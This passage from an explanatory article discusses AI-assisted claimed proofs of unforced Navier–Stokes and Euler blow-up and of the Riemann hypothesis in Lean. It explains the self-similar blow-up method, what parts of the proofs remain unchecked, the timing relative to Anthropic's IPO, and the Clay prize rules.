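| Unforced Euler blow-up | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Paper and Lean code | Human-readable |
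| Unforced Navier–Stokes blow-up | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 79-page paper and Lean code | "Technically human-readable", with a broadly clear strategy, but in need of a proper write-up |
| Riemann hypothesis and GRH | Alpöge, with Claude | Four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code | Lean only, and likely to take some time to digest |

Tao noted heavy use of AI in both fluid papers as well as in the Riemann proof.

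### The two fluid papers

OpenAI had already proved unforced Euler blow-up on 8 September, so the Euler theorem was not new. The day before OpenAI's proof, Buckmaster had written that his and Alpöge's unreleased work on fluids with weakened friction suggested a path to the same result. In the November proof, the fluid starts with a smooth velocity that is zero outside a bounded region, and the velocity's slopes become infinite in a finite time. Coiculescu put the Lean version in a public repository.

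The Navier–Stokes paper was less finished, and its exposition still needed work. It is 79 pages long, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026), and is in Buckmaster's public repository *navier-stokes* with its Lean code. Tao recognised the strategy as one that mathematicians had expected to work, so a specialist could see where the argument was going. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

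Faisal reported on 21 November that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the main numerical calculation on which the proof depends, so readers could not yet check the whole proof.

### The Remark and its archive

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a note, remark.pdf, on his personal website. The note opens with his statement that he believes he has discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude, and that the method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH). He adds that he and Claude have formalized the arguments "without assumptions", which means that the Lean proof does not depend on other, unproved conjectures.

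The note contains very little of the proof. A few sentences for specialists relate the proof to Stepanov's method, which bounds the number of solutions of an equation over a finite field. The note ends with a dated outline of the discovery, which runs from 6 October to 16 November according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude compiled the outline and Alpöge adapted it. He warns in a footnote that he is partly paraphrasing an AI-written summary of mathematics he does not know well, and that it "might make zero sense".

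Another footnote links to the proof itself, a compressed archive split into fourteen files that a reader has to download and join before opening any of the code. The archive holds 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written by hand, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

A computer can check code of that length, but the code gives a human reader little idea of why the theorem is true. Tao's very early impression was that the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with highly symmetric functions. He sent readers to a discussion where Lean users were trying to verify the proof and extract its strategy. The moderators soon limited that thread to questions about Lean. Tao thought it would help that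 mathematicians could ask a human author about the proof.

### Why there was no paper

Alpöge did not yet understand the whole proof. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and said he had little mastery of automorphic forms on the larger groups that the proof uses. Generating a huge document with all the details would have been routine once the Lean code was finished, but he released only the code because he thought it would be inappropriate to post what he called an unreadable travesty of "slop", a common word for bad AI-generated text.

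He had generated a long text anyway, for his own amusement. In the Remark he said it was more than 250,000 pages long and made fun of it for beginning Theorem 1 with the observation that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), an Associated Press report, repeated the page count without comment.

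Alpöge admitted on X on Monday 23 November that the figure was a joke. He explained that he could not produce anything readable anyway, so he had worked from the Lean code to make the text as long as possible. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge's reason for withholding the text still largely applies, because even the shorter version was far from a paper that a mathematician could read.

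In the Remark, Alpöge promises to study the argument, speak about it and write it up properly. He suspects that he made many unnecessary choices in it and expects much shorter proofs to follow quickly.

Alpöge wrote the release in the first person on his own site, whereas OpenAI had announced its September proof as a company. Anthropic did not respond when the Associated Press asked about his claim. Alpöge writes about Anthropic's leadership and praises many people by name, including the mathematicians Manjul Bhargava, Peter Sarnak and Maksym Radziwiłł. This praise does not mean that they had checked the proof. Alpöge says he consulted a few trusted mathematicians before the release, but does not name them.

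Despite the September dispute, he also praises people at OpenAI for their good taste in choosing problems. He says that one of their earlier results, on the Ehrhart conjecture, had convinced him that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved.

### The order of the announcements

As far as the surviving times show, the fluid results did not come out hours after the Remark. Buckmaster announced them on the social network Mastodon at 13:37 UTC, or 8:37 a.m. in New York. This time is calculated from the number in the post's address, which when divided by 65,536 gives the milliseconds since the start of 1970. The same calculation for Tao's Mastodon post about the September results matches its displayed time to the second.

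It is harder to tell when the Remark was posted. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says only that Alpöge published it on Friday. The earliest sign of the news that can be timed is a picture from Scientific American's story about it. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*, a short post by a Bloomberg columnist, reproduces the picture, whose web address contains a time stamp.

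| New York time, 20 November | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:37 a.m. | Buckmaster announces the Euler and Navier–Stokes results |
| 9:05 a.m. | Time stamp on the picture for Scientific American's Riemann story |
| 12:08 p.m. | Lee links to the published story |
| 12:19 p.m. | Tao's blog post covers all three results |

The time stamp probably records when someone last saved the picture, and the magazine may have prepared it before the Remark appeared, so the order of the two announcements remains uncertain. But if the Remark came several hours before Buckmaster's post, Alpöge must have published it in the middle of the New York night, and there is no sign that he did.

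Later that day (hours after Alpöge's announcement, according to Williams), the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a separate draft proof of more than 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shown the draft to other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished it. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo said the manuscript was far from ready and had a number of problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved hours after the Remark appeared. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that assessing a solution takes time.

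### The constraint and the share offering

Alpöge calls the timing of his announcement "horrible". He says the proof came together late on Sunday night, 15 November. The outline's final date, 16 November, fits a session that ran past midnight. He then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, beginning with "Hypothetically, if I were to have . . .", and eventually asked whether he could announce the result.

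They worked out that there was "a constraint to respect". Alpöge says he also asked about "progressively more bizarre ideas", but does not describe them. He says that Anthropic's leaders and the mathematicians he consulted had very similar views about the right thing to do, but he presents the decision not to wait beyond Friday as his alone. The Riemann hypothesis had been sacred to him since childhood, and he felt he "just could not live" if he waited any longer.

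Alpöge does not say what the constraint was, but an obvious candidate is Anthropic's initial public offering. US law restricts what a company may say during an offering, and this one was still pending on the Sunday night. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alpöge released the Remark the next day.

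These dates are consistent with a wait for the offering, but they do not prove that it was the reason, and no one has publicly explained the constraint. The Associated Press mentioned the approaching stock market debut alongside the message to Amodei, but did not report that anyone had confirmed a connection. Its account of the message and Bloomberg's both come from the Remark, so neither is independent evidence of what Alpöge and Amodei discussed.

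Alpöge also rejects an "obvious cynical view" of the timing. He does not say what that view is, but he presumably means the suspicion that Anthropic used the proof to promote its shares. Guo Ruidong raised that suspicion in a Caixin opinion column, *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* ("Was it an accident that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis coincided with the IPO?", 2026). Guo argued that mathematical proofs were becoming the most cost-effective publicity for technology companies that want to keep up the story of progress towards artificial general intelligence.

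Anthropic had already sold the shares when the Remark appeared, so the announcement could not increase the $81.3 billion. Publishing on Monday, before the sale, would have made more sense if the aim had been to raise more money. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the cynical view, but it does not rule out every commercial motive, since a company and its employees still benefit from a high share price after trading begins. Alpöge says that his circumstances make the cynical view "obviously false", but does not say which ones.

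Anthropic's shares did not rise that morning either. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had closed on Thursday at just over $97. Around midday on Friday, Lee noted that they were down about 12%, which would put them at roughly $85, only slightly above the offer price of about $83. The fall is weak evidence about how investors saw the proof, because the whole market was under pressure and the main US share indexes had hit seven-month lows on Thursday.

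## How does the proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force work?

Alpöge and Buckmaster's theorem concerns a fluid with no outside force, so the starting velocity determines the later flow. For some smooth starting velocity, the flow stays smooth until a finite time T, when it blows up. According to Faisal, the theorem covers both fluid that fills all of space and fluid in a periodic box, where the same flow repeats in every cube.

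If u(x, t) solves the equations with viscosity 1, then νu(x, νt) solves them with viscosity ν, because the change multiplies every term by ν². An example for viscosity 1 therefore gives an example for every positive viscosity, and the formulas below use ν = 1.

The proof first computes a flow that almost repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Both steps depend on a symmetry of the equations.

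### A flow that repeats itself at smaller scales

Take any unforced solution, shrink it to half its size and double all its velocities. The new flow also obeys the equations, but it goes through its motion in a quarter of the time. In general, if u(x, t) is a solution, then so is

λu(λx, λ²t)

for every positive number λ. This works because the change multiplies every term of the equations by λ³. The friction term, for instance, gets one factor of λ from the higher velocity and two from its two derivatives in space. The term (u·∇)u gets two factors from its two velocities and one from its single derivative.

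In 1934 Jean Leray suggested looking for blow-up among the flows that this symmetry leaves unchanged. If such a flow exists before time 0, it has to become singular at time 0, as the survey *Self-similar solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations* (2018) explains. A flow is self-similar if it stays the same for every λ, and discretely self-similar if it stays the same only for one particular λ greater than 1 and its powers.

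For example, suppose λ is 2 and one unit of time remains before blow-up. After one cycle of its motion, the flow has the same pattern at half the size. The table shows the core of such a flow over time.

| Cycles completed | Time left | Size | Speed | Energy of the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | about 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |

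The cycles last 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. These durations add up to 1, so the flow completes infinitely many cycles before the blow-up time. Its speed grows without bound although the energy in the core shrinks.

It is easier to study such a flow through a camera that zooms in at the right rate. Write

u(x, t) = (T − t)^(−1/2) U(y, s), with y = x/√(T − t) and s = −log(T − t).

Here y is the position as the camera shows it, and s is a new clock. As t approaches T, s goes to infinity, so the singularity never arrives on the new clock. Putting this into the Navier–Stokes equations and dividing by the common factor (T − t)^(−3/2) gives

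∂U/∂s + ½U + ½(y·∇)U + (U·∇)U = ΔU − ∇P

div U = 0

where P is the rescaled pressure. The two terms with a factor of ½ come from the zoom. The rest are the familiar terms of the original equations.

In these variables, a flow is self-similar if U does not depend on s. For a discretely self-similar flow, U repeats each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of λ². This shrinking adds 2 log λ to s, so U is periodic in s with period 2 log λ, which is about 1.39 when λ is 2. This turns the search for a singularity into a search for a periodic solution, which mathematicians have many tools for.

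The top speed of such a flow grows like 1/√(T − t). Leray proved that the top speed in any unforced blow-up must grow at least this fast, up to a constant factor. The speed in the core of OpenAI's forced vortex grows slightly faster.

### Why a still picture is impossible

Leray's original idea was the still picture, which would have been much easier to compute. In 1996 Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák proved that it cannot happen if the integral of |U|³ over all of space is finite. Their argument uses the quantity

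H = ½|U|² + P + ½ y·U,

which satisfies

ΔH − (U + ½y)·∇H = |curl U|².

The right-hand side is the square of the vorticity, so it is never negative. At a point where H has a maximum, ∇H is zero and ΔH cannot be positive, so the two sides can be equal only if the vorticity is zero there. A fuller version of this argument, called a maximum principle, shows that H is the same everywhere. Then the vorticity is zero everywhere, so if the flow dies away at large distances, its velocity must be zero everywhere.

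The condition on |U|³ did not cover one important case. Away from the singular point, the velocity should stay finite as t approaches T, which requires U to fall off like 1/|y|. The integral of |U|³ is then infinite, though it grows only like the logarithm of the distance. In 1998, Tai-Peng Tsai ruled out this case too, by showing that a still picture is impossible whenever the flow near the singular point satisfies the usual bounds on energy and on energy lost to friction.

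These proofs fail for a loop. When U changes with s, the right-hand side of the equation for H becomes

|curl U|² + (U + ½y)·∂U/∂s.

The new term can be negative, so the maximum principle no longer applies. A suitable loop could therefore exist, but this does not prove that one does.

Other theorems narrow the search. Dongho Chae and Jörg Wolf ruled out discretely self-similar singularities with λ very close to 1, where the loop is so short that the profile barely changes. Tsai, with Chiun-Chuan Chen, Robert Strain and Horng-Tzer Yau, proved that an unforced flow with symmetry about an axis cannot blow up at the rate 1/√(T − t). This rules out the most convenient way to save computing time, which is to assume such a symmetry and work in two space dimensions. The profile U therefore depends on three space coordinates and on s, and a grid with 200 points in each of these four directions has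 1.6 billion points.

### Computing an approximate flow

Buckmaster had already taken part in computer searches for singularities. According to *Quantitative classification of potential Navier-Stokes singularities beyond the blow-up time* (2025), Luo and Hou had found strong numerical signs of blow-up about a decade earlier in an Euler flow next to a wall. Buckmaster, Wang, Lai and Gómez-Serrano re-examined this flow using neural networks. Chen and Hou then proved with computer assistance that it blows up. Hou also found a numerical candidate for blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations.

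By January 2026, specially trained AI systems had found many more candidates in simpler fluid equations, according to Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026). In July, Buckmaster gave a talk on how to turn such candidates into proofs. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) posted its abstract, in which high-precision numerical solutions "serve as the starting point for computer-assisted proofs". Buckmaster therefore publicly described the general method of the November proof two months before the dispute with OpenAI. That method has little in common with the forced constructions that he and Alpöge released in September.

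A search of this kind begins with a guess for U, described by a long but finite list of numbers. The computer puts the guess into the equations and measures the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. It then adjusts the numbers to make the residual smaller. Neural networks can be good at finding a first candidate, and Newton's method can then refine it quickly, since each step roughly squares a small error.

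A small residual is not enough to prove blow-up without a force, however small it is. The approximate flow exactly solves the equations with the residual as a force. In the original variables, this force has size (T − t)^(−3/2) times the residual of U. If the residual is 10^(−10) and the time left is 10^(−8), the force is already 100, and it becomes infinite at time T. The computed flow by itself would therefore prove only the trivial kind of forced blow-up.

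### From an approximate solution to an exact one

The second stage removes the residual completely. The same logic applies to an equation with one unknown number, where one can check every step by hand.

Suppose we want to solve F(x) = 0 and have an approximate solution a. We need three numbers:

- ε is a bound on the residual: |F(a)| ≤ ε.
- K is a bound on the inverse of the slope at a: 1/|F′(a)| ≤ K.
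- C is a bound on the curvature: F(a + h) differs from F(a) + F′(a)h by at most Ch².

Call the last difference Q(h). The exact solution is a + h, where the correction h has to satisfy

h = −(F(a) + Q(h))/F′(a).

This equation has h on both sides, so it does not give the answer directly. But one can put in a trial value of h on the right and get a new value on the left. If |h| is at most r, the new value is at most K(ε + Cr²). The process therefore never leaves the range from −r to r as long as

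K(ε + Cr²) ≤ r.

This quadratic inequality in r has a solution when 4K²Cε is at most 1. If F is quadratic and 4K²Cε is strictly below 1, then for the smallest r that satisfies the inequality, each step also brings any two trial values closer together by a fixed factor. Repeating the step then leads to a single value of h that the step leaves unchanged, called a fixed point, and a + h is an exact solution.

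For example, if F(x) = x² − 2 and a = 1.4, then the residual ε is 0.04, the slope is 2.8 and C is 1. So K is 1/2.8, or about 0.357, and 4K²Cε is about 0.02, well below 1. The smallest possible r is about 0.0144. This proves that x² = 2 has a solution between 1.3856 and 1.4144, without using its value. Starting from h = 0, the first three steps give h = 0.014286, 0.014213 and 0.014214. Adding the last of these to 1.4 gives 1.414214, which matches √2 to six decimal places.

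A small residual does not guarantee a solution. The equation x² + 0.01 = 0 has no real solution, but at a = 0.1 its residual is 0.02, half the residual above. The slope there is 0.2, so K is 5 and 4K²Cε is 2, and the approximation fails the test, as it should. Someone searching numerically could easily mistake such a near miss for a solution, and for a fluid, they could not tell the difference from a picture of the flow.

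The required accuracy also depends heavily on K. If K were 1,000 and C were 10, the residual would have to be below 2.5 × 10^(−8). With a residual of 10^(−9), the exact solution would lie within about 10^(−6) of the approximate one. (These numbers only illustrate the formula.)

### What changes when the unknown is a flow

For a fluid, the unknown is the whole function U, and F(U) is the difference between the two sides of the equation in y and s. The absolute value is replaced by a norm, a single number that measures the size of a function. The curvature bound C is relatively manageable because the equations are quadratic, with two factors of U in the term (U·∇)U and no more than two in any other.

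The bound on ε has to account for rounding errors. In ordinary double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, a computer calculates (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 as 0. Interval arithmetic avoids this problem by storing a lower and an upper limit in place of each number, and rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. In the same precision, it gives an answer between 0 and 2, which includes the correct value, 1. So if it puts the residual between 0 and 10^(−9), that bound is as rigorous as one calculated by hand.

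However, the intervals tend to grow. If x lies between 1.41 and 1.42, a simple program puts x − x between −0.01 and 0.01, because it subtracts the intervals without using the fact that both numbers are the same. After billions of operations, the intervals can become too wide to be useful. Higher precision and careful arrangement of the calculation help limit this growth.

The bound K is usually the hardest part. Dividing by a slope now means solving a linear equation for a small change h in the flow:

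∂h/∂s + ½h + ½(y·∇)h + (V·∇)h + (h·∇)V − Δh + ∇q = g,

where V is the computed flow, q is the change in pressure and g is any given error. K has to bound the size of h in terms of the size of g, for every g at once. A computer can test only finitely many cases, so proofs of this type split the problem up.

Friction damps a ripple of frequency k at a rate of about k², which for very fine ripples is faster than V can amplify them. Far from the centre, V is weak, and the zoom carries disturbances outwards while the term ½h shrinks them. This leaves a finite, though possibly enormous, set of broad features near the centre, which the computer handles.

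An approximate inverse is enough even there. In the example with √2, suppose the computer uses 0.35 as the approximate inverse of 2.8. Their product is 0.98, which differs from 1 by 0.02, so the true inverse is at most 0.35/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.357. For a large matrix, the same calculation gives a guaranteed bound on the size of the true inverse.

Kinetic energy would be a bad choice of norm because the camera keeps enlarging the picture. If a disturbance far from the centre has constant energy in real space, its energy in the picture grows like e^(s/2). A norm that measures the highest speed avoids this problem.

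Another obstacle arises if U is a loop. The same loop with a later starting point also solves the equations, and so does a rotated copy. Some changes h to U therefore produce no error, so there is no finite K. The usual remedy is to fix the loop's starting point and orientation. The loop's length, and with it the factor λ, then becomes an unknown.

### Giving the flow a finite energy

An exact loop is still not the flow described in the theorem, because its total energy is infinite. U falls off like 1/|y|, so the energy within a distance R of the centre grows in proportion to R. The Clay problem requires an initial velocity that decays much faster.

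The natural solution is to cut off the outer part of the flow at the start. Any incompressible flow in space is the curl of another field, so one can multiply that field by a function that falls to zero and then take the curl. The result is incompressible because every curl is, whereas multiplying the velocity itself by the function would make fluid appear or disappear where the cut is. The new flow is smooth, zero outside a large ball and unchanged near the centre.

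The cut moves away quickly as the camera zooms in. If it starts at a distance of 100 in the picture and λ is 2, it is at a distance of 102,400 after ten cycles. It still affects the core, mainly through the pressure, and some small disturbances grow from cycle to cycle.

Two kinds of growing error are harmless. A small shift in the blow-up time appears as an error that grows by a factor of λ² per cycle, and a small shift in the place appears as one that grows by a factor of λ. When λ is 2, a shift of a millionth of the initial time to blow-up is about as large as all the time that remains after ten cycles. The flow still blows up, but at a slightly different time or place, and one corrects for this by centering the rescaling there.

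A disturbance may also grow in some other way and destroy the pattern. Adjusting the starting flow prevents this. Suppose a disturbance z obeys dz/ds = z + 0.01, where 0.01 is the influence of the cut. If z starts at 0, it reaches about 220 by s = 10, but if it starts at exactly −0.01, it stays there forever. A flow can have several such directions of growth, but only finitely many, so finding the right start means choosing finitely many numbers correctly. One can prove by standard arguments that a correct choice exists, without calculating it.

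The periodic box takes little extra work. The scaling symmetry lets us shrink the flow until it fits inside a cube with room to spare, and the copies in neighbouring cubes then affect the core only through a smooth pressure.

### What has been checked

Tao listed the Navier–Stokes proof as formalized in Lean, whereas Faisal wrote a day later that its central evidence was missing. Both descriptions are correct. By Faisal's count the Lean code has roughly 600,000 lines in about 2,270 files, but it assumes that a numerical profile with certain properties exists. In outline, such a theorem looks like this, with invented names:

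```lean
theorem blowup (h : ∃ U, GoodProfile U) :
    ∃ u₀, Smooth u₀ ∧ BlowsUp u₀
```

The first line contains the assumption h, that a good profile U exists. The second line is the conclusion, that some smooth starting velocity u₀ leads to blow-up. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumption without any evidence that the assumption is true.

A reader could easily overlook such a gap. To find it, one has to read the theorem's statement. The command `#print axioms` would not reveal it, because an assumption in the statement is not an axiom.

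Faisal describes the state of the release on 21 November as follows.

| Part | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, 79 pages | The argument in words and formulas | Public |
| Lean code | The step from the assumed profile to blow-up | Public, but the last patch had not gone through a full build |
| Numerical profile | The computed flow, called the certificate | Withheld, with a promise to release it soon |
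| Interval arithmetic with 128-bit numbers | A separate numerical check | Unpublished |

The paper contains a cryptographic hash of the profile, a short string computed from the file. Changing anything in the file would change the string, so once the profile is public, anyone can confirm that it is the one Alpöge and Buckmaster had on 20 November. The hash doesn't show whether the profile has the required properties.

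The unfinished build is a smaller problem than the missing profile. According to a note in the repository, "the patched package was not rebuilt" after a patch on 20 November. A late change can break a working proof, but anyone with the code and enough computing power can run the build and find out. To run the numerical check, they would first have to obtain the profile or compute a suitable one themselves.

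Buckmaster explained the haste in his Mastodon post of 20 November, which Faisal quotes: "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting". He called the write-up unpolished and said it relied heavily on language models. According to Faisal, Scientific American's first report quoted no outside mathematician who vouched for the result.

The interval calculation might eventually move into Lean too. In *So, how fast is numerical computation in Lean?*, George tested FloatLib, a library that proves inequalities by interval arithmetic. A single command proved 281 of the 291 statements in one existing benchmark, and arithmetic with 4,096-bit numbers inside Lean's kernel took surprisingly little computing time. The 128-bit numbers in the Navier–Stokes check should therefore not be an obstacle, but the number of operations might be, since a calculation for a three-dimensional flow is far larger than a typical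 benchmark problem.

As long as the numerical check stays outside Lean, the interval program must also verify exactly the properties that the Lean theorem assumes, with the same equation, norms and constants. A wrong factor of 2 in any of these could leave the theorem unproved even if both programs ran correctly.

Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof does not correspond to the written proof, and gives other examples of AI systems mistranslating mathematics into Lean. He also proves that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is in general harder than deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do for every program.

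That general result concerns the worst case and does not show that any particular translation is wrong. If the Lean statement is the right one and its proof has no unproved assumptions, the theorem holds even if the written proof has a gap or doesn't match the Lean proof. Hansen's concern applies more strongly to the November proof, because its Lean theorem has an unproved assumption. The evidence for that assumption comes from a different program, and someone has to check the translation between that program and Lean.

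### The Euler proof

Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu's theorem on the Euler equations also has no force and starts from a smooth velocity. OpenAI's proof of 8 September was the first to need neither a wall nor a rough starting velocity. Chen and Hou's earlier flow has a wall. Shkoller's *Incompressible Euler Blowup at the C^(1,1/3) Threshold* (March 2026) proved blow-up for starting velocities of limited smoothness. In the class C^(1,1/3), the slopes of the velocity at two points a distance d apart may differ by about d^(1/3). For points a thousandth apart, that is a tenth, whereas in a smooth flow it would be about a thousandth.

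Without friction, much more freedom is available. A self-similar Euler flow can have the form

u(x, t) = (T − t)^(γ−1) U(x/(T − t)^γ),

where the exponent γ determines how fast the camera zooms. Friction forces γ to be 1/2, but the Euler equations leave it open. The energy of the core is proportional to (T − t)^(5γ−2), so it would become infinite if γ were below 2/5. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler*, prove that for a flow of finite energy γ must in fact be greater than 2/5.

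Without friction, one can also build a singularity from layers of ever finer waves, as in the forced proofs of September. With viscosity 1, friction damps a wave of frequency 1,000 at a rate of about a million, so the flow around it would need slopes of about that size to make it grow. The slopes in the layered constructions are far smaller. In the Boussinesq proof, a ripple of frequency λ has a slope of about λ^(1/8), and the next ripple has a frequency of at least λ^202, so full friction would erase it at once.

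The November Euler proof probably also uses layers, since Buckmaster wrote in September that the pair's layered work on weakened friction suggested a path to it. OpenAI's Euler proof has no force to add waves later, so the starting velocity already contains every layer.

The waves have to start very small. A wave with a frequency of one million and a height of 10^(−60) has a ninth derivative of only 10^(−6), so it hardly affects the smoothness of the initial flow. To reach a slope of 1, it has to grow by a factor of 10^54. This takes about 1.24 units of time at a growth rate of 100, and about an eighth of a unit at a rate of 1,000.

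In a layered flow, there is "barely any feedback" from the fine waves to the broad ones, as Tao noted of the forced versions, so a mathematician can treat one layer at a time and prove everything with general estimates. In the discretely self-similar Navier–Stokes flow, neighbouring scales can interact strongly and friction is equally important at all of them. No quantity is small enough to simplify the equations, so the proof requires a precise numerical profile.

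The Euler theorem is also on firmer ground, since it has a readable proof, a public Lean version and OpenAI's separate proof behind it.

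## What does the November proof add to OpenAI's, and who could win the prizes?

OpenAI's September proof established two of the four Clay statements, C and D, about breakdown. It left open A and B, about unforced flows staying smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster's unforced blow-up disproves A and B and proves C and D again, with zero force.

| | OpenAI, 8 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November |
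|---|---|---|
| Equation | Navier–Stokes, every positive viscosity | The same |
| Domain | All of space, and the periodic box | The same |
| Force | Smooth, in a bounded region for a limited time | None |
| Starting velocity | Zero | Smooth and not zero |
| Method | A contracting vortex with pulses around it, controlled by estimates on paper | A computed flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller scales, with an exact solution close by |
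| Verification | Public Lean proof | Public Lean proof that assumes a numerical profile; profile and interval check unreleased on 21 November |
| Named author | OpenAI | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI |
| Clay statements | Proves C and D | Proves C and D, disproves A and B |

The November theorem is the stronger one, but on 21 November outsiders could check less of it.

### How the two theorems are related

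Statement C follows from the November theorem in one small step. The theorem describes a single solution that breaks down, whereas C rules out every solution that is smooth for all time. But two smooth solutions of bounded energy that start from the same state must agree for as long as both exist, so no other such solution can stay smooth past the breakdown.

OpenAI's fluid starts from rest, and one can turn the November flow into an example of that kind too. Suppose u is an unforced flow in the periodic box that blows up at time 1, and p is its pressure. Let χ(t) be a smooth function of time that is 0 near t = 0, rises to 1 by t = 1/2 and then stays there. The flow χu starts from rest. With χp as its pressure, it obeys the Navier–Stokes equations with the force

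f = χ′u − χ(1 − χ)(u·∇)u,

where χ′ is the rate of change of χ. This force is smooth, and it is zero from t = 1/2 onwards. It only sets the fluid moving, and the fluid then blows up by itself. (In the whole of space the force must also die away quickly with distance, which takes a little more work.) The construction does not give everything in OpenAI's theorem, where the moving fluid also stays inside a fixed region until the blow-up.

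Nobody has a similar trick for the other direction. Switching off OpenAI's force just before the blow-up would leave a smooth flow, which could serve as the start of an unforced one. But infinitely many pulses would still be to come, and OpenAI uses the force to start each of them. Without the pulses, nothing balances the equations in the ring around the vortex, and OpenAI's proof doesn't show whether the vortex would blow up anyway or spread out and slow down.

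Making the force smaller doesn't solve this. The density theorem of Cao, Chi and Nie implies that fluid at rest can blow up under a force as close to zero as one likes, if one measures closeness coarsely enough, even though the same fluid never moves when the force is exactly zero.

Nothing suggests that Alpöge and Buckmaster used OpenAI's construction in November. Their method requires a flow that repeats itself under a fixed zoom, and OpenAI's vortex doesn't do this because it becomes more slender as it contracts. Buckmaster also gave a talk on the general method in July, before OpenAI's search began.

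### Which question is the real one?

On the day of OpenAI's release, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that the Clay problem was solved as written, but not as many experts imagine it. Most of them leave the force out of the equations because they had assumed it wouldn't affect whether a flow blows up, so some might regard the forced proof as a loophole.

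OpenAI's best argument is that Fefferman's official text allows a force in two of its four statements, and that this wording stood for 26 years. Fefferman requires every derivative of the force, in space and in time, to fall off faster than any power of the distance and the time, which rules out putting in an infinite force by hand. OpenAI can also argue that real fluids are subject to forces such as gravity, and that if a mild, smooth force can lead to infinite speed, the equations have failed as a description of a fluid.

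The case for the unforced question is that a force can be designed to drive the breakdown. OpenAI chose its flow first and fitted the force to it. The force is smooth, but unlike gravity, it includes infinitely many tiny pushes, each timed for a vortex that is about to collapse. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fluid could blow up without an outside force, the question Leray's work raised in 1934.

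OpenAI is right that its proof answers the problem as the institute worded it. The mathematicians who wanted an unforced example are also right that one would tell them more about fluids. The November theorem answers both versions, so this dispute will matter much less once others have checked the numerical profile.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* inferred from the company's decision not to claim the prize that it doubted whether a forced example would qualify, but this inference is weak. In its announcement, OpenAI stated without reservation that the proof resolves the Millennium problem, and explained that its aim was to report on its models' progress. The prize money can't have mattered much either, since Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) estimates that the computing and electricity cost at least $10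 million, ten times the value of the prize.

### The prize rules

The current rules date from September 2018. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* gives three conditions that a solution has to meet before the institute will consider it:

- A qualifying outlet has published it.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.

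The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) normally requires a qualifying outlet to be a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and a published refereeing process. The institute can relax these requirements if experts advise it that a published solution is probably correct. It may look at independent articles, conferences and awards to judge whether a solution has been accepted. If it then decides that the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field.

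The two years begin when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof, so an announcement or a file on a website does not count. In November Lei and Ren still cited OpenAI's proof as a manuscript. If a journal published it in January 2027, the institute could not award a prize for it before January 2029 unless it changed the rules.

No one can apply for a prize. The institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly, or requests to recognise one, so OpenAI's statement that it does not intend to claim the prize has no definite effect under the rules. The institute can choose a winner who doesn't want the money, as it did in 2010 when it awarded the only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, to Grigori Perelman. He had posted his proof as preprints in 2002 and 2003. He declined the prize and, according to Daily Baltic, objected that the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose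 work he considered important to his own.

The institute can give a prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give none. It has promised to give "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it can mention the people who published them in the citation or recommend including those people in the award. If it can't decide who deserves the credit, it may give no prize. It can reconsider, but only after new information has emerged and two more years have passed.

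The rules contain nothing about machines or specifically about companies. "Any person" may be eligible, apart from people with certain ties to the institute. An AI model is not a legal person. A company is one for many purposes, and the section of the US tax code that the institute uses to exclude insiders covers some corporations as well as individuals. However, the rules also refer to heirs, which only human beings have. A lawyer could argue for or against a company's eligibility, but the institute alone interprets the rules, and it can change them.

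### Who could win the Navier–Stokes prize?

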